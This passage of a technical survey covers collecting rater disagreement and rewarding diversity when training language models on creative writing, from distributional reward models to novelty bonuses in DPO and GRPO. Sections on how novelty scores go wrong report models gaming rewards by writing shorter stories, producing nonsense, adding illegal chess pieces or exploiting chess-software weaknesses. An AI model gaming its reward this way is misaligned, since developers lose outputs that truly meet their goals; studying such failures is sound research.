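The gap also doesn't show why the votes split. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that a Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only by moving two scores closer together. A gap of 0.405 could mean that 60% of people firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B, or that everyone is nearly indifferent and leans slightly towards A. Losing B leaves many people worse off only in the first case.

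### Telling differences of taste from mistakes

Some disagreement is not worth keeping. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) lists careless answers, ambiguous items and missing information as causes unrelated to raters' views. Data collectors need a way to find out how much of the disagreement comes from these causes.

The most direct way to test whether disagreement reflects real differences in preference is to show the same people the same pair again after a week or more. If everyone were nearly indifferent and chose A 60% of the time, a person's two answers would differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), as often as the answers of two different people. If 60% firmly preferred A and 40% firmly preferred B, two people would still differ 48% of the time, but a person's two answers would always match. The less often people change their own answers, relative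 to how often they disagree with each other, the more of the disagreement comes from real differences in preference.

Xu and Jurgens cite research by Abercrombie and colleagues (2025) in which annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If that rate held for jokes and every answer were equally likely to be a slip, the chance of a slip would be about 15%, since 2 × 0.146 × 0.854 ≈ 0.25. Slips alone would then turn unanimous agreement into an 85/15 split, so they couldn't explain a 60/40 split, but they would make a true 64/36 split look like 60/40.

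A second test is whether groups differ consistently. The collector compares two groups, such as poets and general readers, on half of the items, then checks for the same difference in the other half. Chance differences should mostly disappear. But similar averages across demographic groups don't prove that disagreement is noise. Xu and Jurgens report that demographic traits do not consistently explain disagreement on less socially charged tasks, and that moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background did. Taste in jokes may not depend on any trait the collector recorded.

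It is also worth checking whether a rater's past choices predict later ones. If someone prefers the surreal joke on ten prompts and again on the eleventh, the preference is probably real, whichever group they belong to.

The pattern of scores is weaker evidence. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that, among repeat ratings in HelpSteer2, helpfulness scores for the same response differed by at least two points in 43% of cases and formed separate clusters in 28%. The paper describes this as structured disagreement, but a few ratings can easily leave a gap by chance. If three people's scores came independently from a single-peaked distribution, with probabilities of 5%, 10%, 20%, 35% and 30% for scores from 0 to 4, they would differ by at least two points 58% of the time.

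Wang, He and colleagues also examined MultiPref, in which several people compare each pair of responses. Raters took opposite sides on overall preference in 46% of cases, but agreed completely about harmlessness in 87%. Careless clicking alone would not produce such a difference between questions. But most of the responses may have been harmless, which would make that question easy.

### Twenty-five ratings per response

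Infinity-Chat, the dataset that Jiang and colleagues released with *Artificial Hivemind*, has far more ratings per item than most preference data. For each of 50 open-ended prompts, they sorted the models' responses into 15 clusters and took one from each, so that raters would not see 15 near-copies. Twenty-five people scored each response from 1 to 5, which gave 18,750 labels. Another 12,500 labels came from 10 pairs of responses per prompt, with 25 people judging each pair on a five-point scale from "much better" through "similar" to "much worse". In all, 2,296 people supplied the 31,250 labels.

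Jiang and colleagues measured disagreement by Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of raters who chose each option. Entropy is 0 if all 25 raters agree and 2.32 if they divide evenly among five options. For pairs, the entropy values cluster towards the high end of the scale, and on some pairs nearly equal numbers of raters chose each option. Agreement on the scores for single responses also varied widely.

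However, entropy doesn't distinguish mild from strong disagreement. If half the raters call A slightly better and half call it much better, the entropy is 1, the same as if half call A much better and half call B much better. A majority vote would hide a preference for B only in the second case. A collector should therefore also report how many raters chose each side.

Jiang and colleagues then tested how well three kinds of automatic score tracked the average human rating: the likelihood of a response under 56 language models, scores from six reward models, and ratings from four versions of a model judge. The table gives average rank correlations for all 750 responses and for the most disputed ones. They measured disagreement by entropy for the first two subsets and by the share of raters outside the largest group for the last.

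| Automatic score | All 750 | 120 with highest entropy | 60 with highest entropy | 60 with smallest majorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model likelihood | 0.36 | 0.17 | −0.03 | 0.18 |
| Reward models | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Model judges | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

They conclude that likelihood, judges and reward models all track people less well where raters disagree, however one measures disagreement, but the results are less consistent. The correlation for likelihood falls sharply under most of the measures. For judges, the correlation is still 0.28 on the 60 responses with the highest entropy, but it drops to 0.12 if the five options are merged into three before entropy is calculated. When disagreement is measured by the size of the majority, the reward models do about as well on disputed responses as on the full set. A correlation based on 60 responses also has a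 standard error of about 0.13.

Selecting the most disputed responses also explains some of the drops in correlation. When ratings spread across the whole scale, their average must be near the middle, so the most disputed responses have similar averages and even a perfect judge would have little variation to predict. The problem is greater for pairs. GPT-4o's overall verdict correlated with people's preferences at 0.24 across all 500 pairs and at 0.03 on the 325 most disputed, which are the pairs where the average preference is closest to a tie.

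A reward model could handle such ties by giving the two responses nearly equal scores. Jiang and colleagues' stronger complaint is that reward models often give clearly different scores to responses that people rate about equally, which pushes training towards one of them for no good reason.

### Predicting a spread of scores

One way to use the extra labels is to have the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each response. Fang and colleagues use a bell curve with mean r and standard deviation s, so the chance that a rater prefers A to B is

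P(A preferred to B) = Φ( [r(A) − r(B)] / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Comparisons alone can't determine r and s. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a developer can't tell strong preferences with wide disagreement from weak preferences with little.

Their solution is to also ask whether each response passes a low threshold and whether it passes a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 1 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. The mugging pun is acceptable to 98% of people but excellent to only 2%, while the surreal joke is acceptable to 69% and excellent to 31%. Both fitted curves have a mean of 2, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the pun and 2 for the surreal joke. An average score alone would not show that nearly a third of people find the surreal joke excellent.

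Fang and colleagues report better reward models and better trained language models on four datasets with divided preferences. They had no human threshold labels, so they derived them from other reward models or model judges. Someone starting a new collection could ask raters directly. A pass-or-fail question for the quality floor already supplies the lower threshold, so only the question about excellence would be new.

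A bell curve can't represent raters who split into two camps. Wang, He and colleagues instead train a small network that starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a score. Running it 32 times on the same response gives 32 plausible scores, which can form any pattern. On HelpSteer2's repeat ratings for helpfulness, the predicted scores would have to move 0.80 points to match the human distribution, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicts the same overall distribution for every response. For correctness, the network beat the baseline on this measure but did slightly worse on two others.

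The network also produced separate clusters for 63% of the responses that people scored both high and low, and for 38% of those whose scores were within a point of each other. It therefore detects some disagreement but often predicts it where there was little.

How a developer uses the spread matters as much as predicting it. Wang, He and colleagues usually average the 32 scores, which loses the disagreement again. In another test, they subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from the average and chose the best responses slightly more accurately. That rule would give the pun 1.8 and the surreal joke 1.2, so it penalises responses that some people love and others hate. A developer who wants range could instead add a small bonus for spread, but only for responses above the quality floor, since confusing responses can also divide raters.

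### Separate rewards for groups

A developer can also fit a separate reward to each group of raters. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved that a single reward must misfit a group's preferences by at least a certain amount, which grows as the group gets smaller or its preferences more distinctive. In one of their experiments, most of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. The model trained on a single reward wrote positive reviews without regard to length.

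Their alternative finds the groups automatically. It assigns each rater to the reward that best explains their choices, refits each reward, and repeats. It then trains the language model to raise the average reward of whichever group is worst off. Suppose one group gives joke A one point and joke B none, and the other does the opposite. Ignoring the KL penalty, the model does best by writing each joke half the time, so both groups average 0.5. This restores joke B, but not in the raters' 60/40 proportions.

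The rule meant to protect the minority doesn't always produce variety, however. If both groups give 0.6 to a third joke, C, then writing C every time gives the worse-off group 0.6, while any mixture of A and B gives it at most 0.5. The rule therefore favors writing the same inoffensive joke every time. Serving each group with its own model would avoid this compromise, as long as users could choose between the models.

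More recent work has focused on what the developer needs to know about the raters. Xu and Jurgens describe NUTMEG (2025), which estimates a separate true label for each demographic group and so can discount careless answers without treating a group's view as an error. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites work by Shirali and colleagues on finding the single model with the highest average reward across types of user. Finding that model may require knowing each annotator's identity or type, which datasets often omit.

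*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes fitting a small set of reward functions, each with consistent preferences, so that the share of functions scoring one response above another matches the share of raters who prefer it. If raters split 60/40 between jokes A and B, three of five functions would score A higher. A developer could train a language model on each function and pick one of the models at random for each request. Each model would nearly always write the joke its function scores higher, but users overall would see A about 60% of the time. The method needs only the vote counts, without any record of who voted.

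### Simulated juries and matching a population

Jury learning, introduced by Gordon and colleagues in 2022, predicts how individual raters would vote on a new item. According to Xu and Jurgens, the model combines representations of the text, the rater and the rater's demographic group. The developer chooses the make-up of the jury, for example four poets, four genre novelists and four general readers, and the model predicts their votes. Choosing a jury makes explicit whose taste counts. But if the developer takes the majority of the predicted votes, the minority's views are again discarded.

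Xu and Jurgens describe two newer methods for predicting individual annotators' labels. DEM-MoE (2026) uses specialised parts of a network to represent combinations of demographic traits, and a 2025 method by Ignatev and colleagues generates a small set of model adjustments for each annotator. But nobody appears to have used a simulated jury to train a language model to write more varied text. Predictions for a rater with few labels would also depend heavily on the rater's group, and a group's average can be a poor guide to any one member.

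The most direct approach skips the reward and trains the model to give answers in the same proportions as people. For the two jokes, this means minimising

−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

where q is the model's probability of writing A. The minimum is at q = 0.6, so the split survives training.

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tried this with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. On unseen multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys, training reduced the average distance between the model's answers and the public's from 0.22 to 0.13, where 0 is a perfect match. Choosing the best single temperature reduced the distance only to 0.17. Temperature can spread a model's answers more evenly, but it can't change which answer is most likely.

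Open-ended answers were harder. Jo used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, which asks 100 people things like "Besides books, name something people read." On unseen questions, training reduced the distance between the model's answers and people's from 0.74 to 0.67, where 1 means no overlap. The trained model gave none of the people's answers for about 20% of those questions, down from about 30% before training. Stories would be harder still, because nobody can list every acceptable story and the share of people who would write each one.

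### A range of opinion without originality

All these methods can recover only the range of raters' views about the responses they see, which may all be unoriginal. *Family Feud* questions are an extreme case. Of the 100 people who named something to read, 49 said magazines and 43 said newspapers, so a model that matched them perfectly would give one of those two answers 92% of the time. Jo reports that the model trained on these questions lost creative abilities, though a larger model or a different mix of training data might do better.

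The same limit applies to preferences. If raters split 60/40 between the mugging pun and an equally overused pun about roasting, keeping that split in the labels teaches the model two clichés instead of one. If every rater prefers both puns to an original joke, there is no disagreement about that joke to preserve, and it still ranks last.

Disagreement might help a collector find original responses, because some people may love an unusual joke that others hate. To test this, the collector could check whether the spread of each response's quality scores correlates with originality scores from a separate group of raters. Even if the correlation were strong, spread would only help the collector choose which responses to read more closely, since an ambiguous or offensive response can divide people just as sharply.

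### Privacy, small groups and cost

Repeat tests, group rewards and simulated juries all require some record of who gave each answer. A random ID hides the rater's name but links all of that person's choices. An acquaintance could recognise someone from a hundred choices about grief, religion or humour, combined with their age and nationality. It is probably safest to keep IDs and demographic details in a restricted file and publish only the vote counts for each item. Outsiders could still fit pairwise calibrated rewards, but they couldn't test whether individual raters were consistent.

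When only one or two raters on an item belong to a group, publishing the group's answers could reveal an individual's opinion while showing almost nothing about the group. About 5% of Infinity-Chat's raters who gave their ethnicity described themselves as mixed. With random assignment, a panel of 25 would include one or two of them on average and none about a quarter of the time. Collectors can recruit extra people from small groups, weight their answers correctly in overall totals, and, before publication, combine any group with fewer than about ten raters on an item with other groups.

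Even 25 raters give only a rough measure of a split. If 60% of people prefer A, a random panel of 25 will favour B about 15% of the time, and estimating the share to within five percentage points would take about 370 people. Combining evidence across items helps. Xu and Jurgens report that partial pooling, which lets estimates for raters or groups differ while using data from the others, often works best.

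Jiang and colleagues paid an average of $15 an hour. At that rate, and assuming one minute per judgement, 25 ratings of a pair would cost $6.25 before fees, so $10,000 would pay for 1,600 pairs with 25 raters each, or about 13,300 with three. A collector could start with five raters per pair and add the other 20 only if those five disagree. The collector would then need all 25 ratings for 91% of pairs on which people divide 60/40, but only 23% of those on which they divide 95/5. A random sample of pairs should get all 25 raters even if the first five agree, to show how much disagreement the early stopping misses. Community Alignment already has labels from at least ten people on some of its prompts, which can also help with planning.

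## Turning labels into a reward for being different

An ordinary reward model scores each response on its own. A developer who wants to reward range directly needs a score for a response y to a prompt x that also depends on a set S of other responses, for example:

r(y | x, S) = q(x, y) + λ × d(y, S) if q(x, y) is above the quality floor, and q(x, y) otherwise

Here q is the quality score, d is the distance between y and the responses in S, and λ is the weight on that distance. If S already holds four mugging puns, a fifth gets little bonus for distance, while the first cold-brew joke gets a large one. A similar reward measures how much a response adds to a set's score.

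### What to compare a response with

The simplest choice for S is the batch of responses the model has just written to the same prompt. A bonus for distance within the batch rewards diversity, but a model that wrote the same four jokes in every batch would earn the full bonus. Adding earlier outputs to S would expose the repetition.

If S is a fixed corpus, the bonus rewards novelty instead. *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, 2025) takes the harmonic mean of a quality score and the share of a response's short word sequences that never appear in the model's training data. This count is possible only for models with public training data, and comparing outputs with a fixed corpus doesn't test whether they differ from one another.

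A bonus based on a response's average distance from the others in its batch suits a developer who wants to weaken a dominant kind of answer, while one based on the distance to the nearest response suits a developer who wants to discourage copies. Suppose a batch holds four mugging puns and two near-identical cold-brew jokes, and the distance is 0 between jokes of the same kind and 1 between jokes of different kinds. A cold-brew joke's average distance from the other five responses is 0.8 and a pun's is 0.4, so the average favours the less common kind. The distance to the nearest response is 0 for all six, because each has another joke of its kind in the batch, so a bonus based on it favours neither kind.

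The developer must also decide where in training to apply the bonus. The bonus can determine which pairs the model learns from, how much each pair counts, or what reward a response receives during reinforcement learning.

### Diverse Preference Optimization

*Diverse Preference Optimization* changes only the choice of pairs. For each prompt, the method works as follows.

1. Sample a pool of responses from the model.
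2. Score each response with a reward model or a rule.
3. Find the range between the lowest and highest scores. Responses within a percentage ρ of that range from the top form the chosen set, and those within ρ of the bottom form the rejected set.
4. Take the rarest response from the chosen set and the commonest from the rejected set.
5. Train on that pair with ordinary DPO.

A response can count as rare if the model gives it a low probability, if it uses words that seldom appear in the pool, or if another language model picks it as the most different. The example below uses probability, with invented figures for six responses to a request for a coffee joke.

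| Response | Quality score | Chance that the model writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Mugging pun | 9.0 | 30% |
| Mugging pun, reworded | 8.6 | 20% |
| Cold-brew joke | 8.0 | 4% |
| Joke about the price of a latte | 6.0 | 2% |
| Muddled pun about coffee grounds | 2.0 | 15% |
| String of random words | 1.0 | 0.1% |

DPO pairs usually match the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. Here, that would train the model to prefer the mugging pun to the random words, which encourages the joke it already writes most. The scores span 8 points, so with ρ at 30%, the chosen set contains responses within 2.4 points of the highest score, and the rejected set contains those within 2.4 points of the lowest. The first three jokes are in the chosen set and the last two responses are in the rejected set, so the model learns to prefer the cold-brew joke to the muddled pun.

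With ρ at 10%, the pair would be the reworded mugging pun and the random words. With ρ at 50%, every response falls into one set or the other, and the joke about the price of a latte replaces the cold-brew joke. Raising ρ therefore yields rarer responses but allows worse ones.

The cut-off is also relative to the pool, so it doesn't guarantee a minimum quality. In a pool of six bad jokes, the least bad ones would still form the chosen set. A single terrible response can lower the cut-off too. If the random words scored −11 instead of 1, the range would be 20 points, and a ρ of 30% would put the cut-off 6 points below the top score, low enough to include the latte joke. A developer can prevent both problems by adding a fixed minimum score.

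Training also fails to discourage the random words when ρ is 30%, because they appear in neither half of the pair. In one experiment, the researchers added pairs of valid and invalid outputs to keep quality from falling.

That experiment asked Llama 3.1 8B to invent people with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The original model named more than 10% of them Astrid. The researchers generated 10,000 people from each trained model and divided the number of distinct names, cities or occupations by the number of valid outputs. The average over the three attributes was 24.1% for the original model, 8.5% after DPO and 54.1% after the new method, when both methods kept sampling fresh responses during training. So DPO made the output less varied. The paper's figure of 45.6% more diversity is the difference in percentage points between the new method and DPO, and the new method's share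 of distinct values was more than six times as high.

The reported 74.6% increase in story diversity refers to lists of keywords rather than full stories. The model trained with the new method listed five keywords for a story with a given title. With ρ at 30%, its lists contained 74.6% more distinct words than those of a model trained with DPO, while the average quality score was 6.4% lower. The original model then wrote one-paragraph stories from both sets of keywords. Stories from the new method's keywords had only 15% more distinct words than stories from the DPO model's keywords, and 6% more than stories from the original model's own keywords.

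The choice of criterion had a large effect on how varied the keyword lists were. Compared with the original model, selecting by probability raised the number of distinct words by 35%, selecting by word frequency raised it by 16%, and asking a much larger Llama model to judge diversity raised it by only 2%.

These experiments used no new human labels. The quality scores came from a rule that checked the output's format for the invented people, and from an existing reward model, ArmoRM, for the keywords. ArmoRM also scored the finished keywords and stories. The results therefore show that the outputs still scored well with the reward model used to choose the pairs, but they don't show that readers liked them.

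### Weighting pairs by how unusual the winner is

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, instead change how much each pair counts. They define a response's deviation, δ, as its average distance from the other responses to the same prompt. The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range* explains that they compute these distances from text embeddings. Training then multiplies each pair's DPO loss by the winner's deviation:

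−δ(chosen) × log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected)

Suppose 60% of raters prefer joke A and 40% prefer joke B, but A has a deviation of 0.4 and B has a deviation of 0.6. Weighting each vote by the deviation of the preferred joke gives both jokes a total weight of 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4 for A and 0.4 × 0.6 for B). The loss is then smallest when the two scores are equal, so B, the less usual joke, is no longer scored lower for being less popular.

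The stories in Chung and colleagues' data, like those in LitBench, come from Reddit, and readers' votes determine the winners. Each pair has only one winner, so the weights can't balance opposing votes as they do in the example. Instead, they make the model learn more from unusual winners than from ordinary ones. Deviation measures how unusual a story is compared with other human-written stories, so a plot that people often write but the model never does would get a low weight.

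Their best model, which has 8 billion parameters, wrote stories about as varied as those in the human dataset and similar in quality to those of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The method needs several responses to each prompt, because two responses are always equally far from each other. Quality fell when the researchers trained on too few responses per prompt, but they could restore it by adjusting the loss or using only high-quality stories. The method sets no minimum quality, so a weak story with an unusual plot gets a high weight if it is preferred to a weaker one. Ismayilzada and colleagues similarly add signals for several aspects of creativity to the preference objective.

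### Adding the bonus during reinforcement learning

In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of responses to each prompt. Training subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the response. If the model writes six answers to a maths problem and all are correct, they all have an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from them, even if one answer uses a different method from the other five.

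Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, give each correct answer a bonus of

1 − (its highest similarity to any answer in memory)

The memory holds embeddings of the six most recent correct answers to the problem, and the comparison also includes the other answers in the current group. Wrong answers get no bonus, however unusual they are.

The novelty bonus is added after GRPO has standardised the rewards. Suppose all six answers are correct, five earn a bonus of 0.05, and one earns 0.40. Their standardised rewards are all zero, so the bonuses become the advantages, and training encourages the new method eight times as strongly as the others. If the bonuses were added before standardising, the advantages would be −0.45 for the five similar answers and 2.24 for the other. Five bonuses of 0.05 and one of 0.06 would give exactly the same advantages, so a trivial difference would count as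 much as a large one.

Hu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. It solved 66.4% of problems at least once in 16 attempts when trained with GRPO, 70.6% with the novelty bonus, and 73.2% when training also restarted hard problems from promising partial solutions. Multiplying the bonus by five in that last version lowered the share to 60.9%, which was worse than having no bonus.

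Stories have no answer key, so their quality scores must come from another source. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to compare pairs of role-playing responses. The method, PPR-GDE, runs each comparison in both orders and drops the pair if the verdict changes. The losing response gets a fixed penalty, and the winning response gets a reward that shrinks if it is longer than the shortest winner.

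PPR-GDE then adds a diversity bonus based on how far a response's embedding is from the average embedding of its subgroup. The bonus runs from 0 for the closest response to 1 for the farthest, unless the responses in the subgroup are so similar that none of them gets one. Losing responses can also earn the bonus, which is safe only while it is too small to outweigh the gap in reward between winning and losing.

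The researchers tested the method on three models with up to 3 billion parameters and sorted the responses into clusters by meaning. With the largest model, the average number of clusters fell from 3.28 before reinforcement learning to 2.27 with PPR-GDE and 1.98 with GRPO, so the bonus reduced the loss of diversity but did not prevent it. Replacing the pairwise comparisons with ordinary scores raised the number of clusters to 7.67 but lowered the score for staying in character from 4.99 to 4.22, which suggests that the diversity bonus had begun to dominate the reward.

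### How novelty scores go wrong

A computed distance only approximates the differences that readers notice, and training can raise the score without adding any of them. Writing less is often the easiest way to raise it. A long story has to repeat words such as "the" and "said", so the share of distinct words tends to fall with length. *Diverse, not Short* reports that ArmoRM also gave shorter stories higher scores. In pairs of very short stories selected with the paper's own version of Diverse Preference Optimization, the chosen stories were on average 50 words shorter than the rejected ones.

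Their remedy starts with two drafts of each story, the model's first attempt and a rewrite with instructions to avoid repetition. The rewrite becomes the chosen response only if it is more diverse than the first draft, differs from it in length by at most five words, and has a higher quality score than both that draft and the median of all first drafts. To compare stories of different lengths, the researchers also rank each story's diversity among stories with the same number of words.

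Four annotators compared 280 pairs of stories for diversity. They chose the length-matched method over Diverse Preference Optimization in 52% to 73% of comparisons, depending on the annotator. This is only modest support, because two of the four were involved in the study and the pairs were the ones with the least overlap in wording. Length matching also did not fully control length, since the trained models began to write longer stories.

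Nonsense is another easy way to produce novelty. In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025) trained a model to compose chess positions with a single, surprising winning move. When rewarded for good puzzles, the model repeated one high-scoring puzzle, even with an added incentive for varied output. Training also favoured boards with extra pieces, such as a third black knight, which raised both the reward and the measured variety.

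The researchers gave no reward to boards with more of any piece than at the start of a game, and they used a KL penalty and real positions to keep the puzzles realistic. They rewarded a puzzle only if it was good and differed enough from others in the batch and from a sample of earlier successes. Novelty beyond that threshold did not increase the reward, so the model had less incentive to produce extreme boards.

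The share of outputs that met the standard for a good puzzle rose from 0.22% to 2.5%. Eight strong players then rated the creativity of ten puzzles from each source from 0 to 3. Automatically selected puzzles from the trained model averaged 2.10, compared with 1.70 for those from the site that supplied the training data and 2.39 for those from books. Some puzzles still exploited weaknesses in the chess software, for example by letting the defender give pointless checks.

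*Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025) describes training on a computed score for value and originality. Adding a KL penalty reduced the gain in novelty but improved quality in at least one comparison.

Training can also produce new wording without new ideas. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that stories' emotional arcs and types of opening still became less varied after training designed to preserve diversity. Measures based on wording or embeddings can fail to detect this loss of variety. Earlier, Lee and colleagues found that rewarding computed diversity reduced the number of approaches in a model's maths solutions.

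Some distance measures depend less on surface wording than others. Hu and colleagues compared a measure based on embeddings with one based on counts of four-word sequences. Both gave similar accuracy on a single attempt, but with 16 attempts the model trained with embeddings solved 73.2% of problems, while the model trained with word sequences solved 68.2%. But embeddings added about 200 seconds to each training step, compared with about 37 for word sequences. For fiction, a developer could measure the distance between one-sentence plot summaries like those suggested for raters, so that changing only the wording would earn little reward.

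### A target that moves as the model changes

If novelty means low probability under the current model, the target changes during training. The cold-brew joke gets a large bonus while it is rare, but the bonus shrinks as the model learns to write it. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) argue in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* that such a target drifts towards whatever the model already does well. They instead measure how surprising a response is to a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning.

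They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles and gave the bonus only to correct solutions. Each solution could run to 25,000 tokens, most of them predictable, so they averaged surprise over only the 100 least predictable tokens. On 100 hard maths problems, the model solved 36% at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 29% without the bonus. Success on a single attempt barely changed, from 2.8% to 3.2%. They did not compare the frozen copy with the current model at full scale, so the results are stronger evidence for the bonus than for the argument about drift.

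The earlier formula for the best possible trained model shows what a frozen target does. Suppose the bonus is −λ log p(y), where p is the reference model. It works directly against the typicality term α log p(y), so the exponent on p(y) becomes

γ = 1 + (α − λ)/β

The table shows the effect on three equally useful jokes when α is twice β, as in the earlier example.

| Bonus weight λ | γ | First joke | Second joke | Third joke |
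|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 2β | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 3β | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4β | −1 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

When λ equals α, the bonus cancels the raters' preference for typical text. A large enough bonus makes the rarest joke the most common one, and the joke still receives the bonus because its probability under the frozen copy stays low. With γ at −1, a string with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference model would appear 200,000 times as often as the third joke if the two had equal quality scores. A developer who uses a frozen target therefore needs to set a strict minimum quality score.

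A bonus based on the current model's probabilities can't overshoot this way. The exponent becomes (α + β)/(λ + β), which is 0.6 when λ is 4β and never falls below zero. But the formula divides usefulness by λ + β instead of β, so a large bonus also weakens the model's preference for better responses.

A memory of recent outputs also changes as new outputs replace old ones. In Hu and colleagues' method, an approach drops out of memory after six more correct answers and can then count as new again, so a model could in principle keep being rewarded for novelty by alternating between a few approaches. A longer memory would reduce this risk but require more comparisons.

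### Did people's judgements shape the novelty scores?

Some of these methods used people's judgements to assess quality, but not to measure how different an output was. Chung and colleagues used Reddit votes to choose the winning stories and embeddings to calculate the deviations. Feng and colleagues tuned their measure of how surprising a winning move is on 84 examples chosen to capture what players find counter-intuitive. They used that measure to decide whether a puzzle was good enough, and edit distances and the model's uncertainty to decide whether it was new. In *Diverse, not Short*, people judged diversity only after training.

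The closest thing to a learned novelty score comes from NoveltyBench, a test of how varied a model's answers are. According to Ismayilzada and colleagues, the test uses a small classifier trained on 1,000 pairs of responses that people had labelled as equivalent or different. The classifier sorts a model's answers into groups, and the novelty score is the number of groups. A second score is based on a hypothetical user who asks for another answer with a fixed probability, and an answer adds to that score only if it belongs to a new group.

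Both scores depend on the other responses, so a developer could turn either into a reward. *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* uses NoveltyBench only to evaluate models trained on a different score. None of the training methods described here learns its novelty reward from human labels. A collector whose raters have sorted responses by idea could train a similar classifier on those labels and use it as the distance d. The reward would then be based on differences that raters recognised, such as a new premise, rather than those measured by an embedding.

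## Piloting a design and counting its cost

A new way of collecting labels can raise a novelty score without giving users a wider range of good answers, so it makes sense to try it on a small scale first. In a pilot, a developer trains one model on labels collected the old way and another on labels collected the new way, then compares their outputs.

### Setting up a fair comparison

Zhang, Milli and colleagues compared three sources of candidates using the same prompts, judge and training methods, which makes their experiment a good template. Its weakness is that the KL coefficient β varied between some runs. A pilot could train on both sets of labels at the same three values of β, then compare models that ended up about equally far from the reference model.

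If the new design changes the candidates, the question and the raters together, the pilot shows only whether the whole package works. A third set of labels, with the new candidates and the old question, would show how much the candidates contribute. The designs should also have equal budgets, so if a new label costs twice as much as an old one, the old design should get twice as many labels. Training each model three times with different random seeds shows how much results vary by chance.

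The test prompts should not appear in training, and most of them should allow many good answers. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 such prompts for *NoveltyBench* and had GPT-4o pick 1,000 more from real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o's choices agreed with human labels on 85 of the 100 prompts they checked. They note that the vast majority of real prompts do not allow several valid answers. A pilot therefore also needs a few hundred factual questions, to check that training on the new labels hasn't made the model's factual answers vary.

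Each request should start a new conversation, because three leading models roughly matched the diversity of eight human writers when their previous answers were in the conversation and they were asked for a different one. Asking the old model for a different answer is therefore a free alternative to collecting new labels, at least for users who want several answers.

The developer should choose the measures before seeing any results. Otherwise, they could pick measures that show either a large or a small trade-off between diversity and quality. Jain and colleagues found a large trade-off when they measured diversity by vocabulary and quality by a reward model's scores, but a small one when model judges used definitions of diversity and quality suited to each task.

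A written rule might require three things:

- the number of distinct, acceptable ideas in ten responses rises by at least one;
- the new model's single responses win at least 45% of blind comparisons with the old model's, even at the low end of the margin of error;
- accuracy on factual questions falls by no more than two points.

If the difference between the models has a standard deviation of two ideas across prompts, 150 open-ended prompts would give a margin of error of about 0.3 ideas on the first requirement.

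### What the diversity measures count

The table gives five measures for sets of four coffee jokes, calculated as if jokes of the same kind were identical and jokes of different kinds had nothing in common. Coverage is out of four listed kinds.

| Set | Distinct ideas | Average distance | Vendi score | Coverage | Distinct and acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four mugging puns | 1 | 0 | 1 | 25% | 1 |
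| Three puns, one cold-brew joke | 2 | 0.50 | 1.75 | 50% | 2 |
| Two puns, two cold-brew jokes | 2 | 0.67 | 2 | 50% | 2 |
| One joke of each kind | 4 | 1 | 4 | 100% | 4 |
| One pun, three random strings | 4 | 1 | 4 | 25% | 1 |

NoveltyBench counts two responses as distinct if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one. A classifier groups the responses by comparing each new one with a random member of each existing group, and starts a new group if none matches.

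The main text gives the classifier's accuracy as 79%, but an appendix gives it as 71%. Even if the classifier misjudged only 20% of pairs, with independent errors, it would count ten rewordings of one joke as about two ideas and ten different jokes as about five and a half. A real improvement would therefore look smaller than it is.

The count also ignores quality. Llama 3.2 1B gave 6.74 distinct answers out of ten and Gemma 2 2B gave 5.66, but Gemma scored higher on a second measure, 4.63 against 2.81. This measure adds up the quality of the answers a user would see:

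utility = (1 − p)/(1 − p^k) × Σ p^(i−1) × u(i)

Here k is the number of answers, u(i) is the quality of answer i on a scale of 1 to 10, or zero if it repeats an earlier idea, and p is the chance that the user asks for another answer, set at 0.8. Ten copies of an answer with a quality of 8 score 1.8, while ten different answers with a quality of 5 score 5. The quality scores come from a reward model, so they could reintroduce a preference for typical text.

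The average embedding distance between responses is easy to compute, but it rises little as more ideas are added to a set that already has several. In a large set of responses split evenly among unrelated ideas, going from four ideas to eight raises the average only from 0.75 to 0.875.

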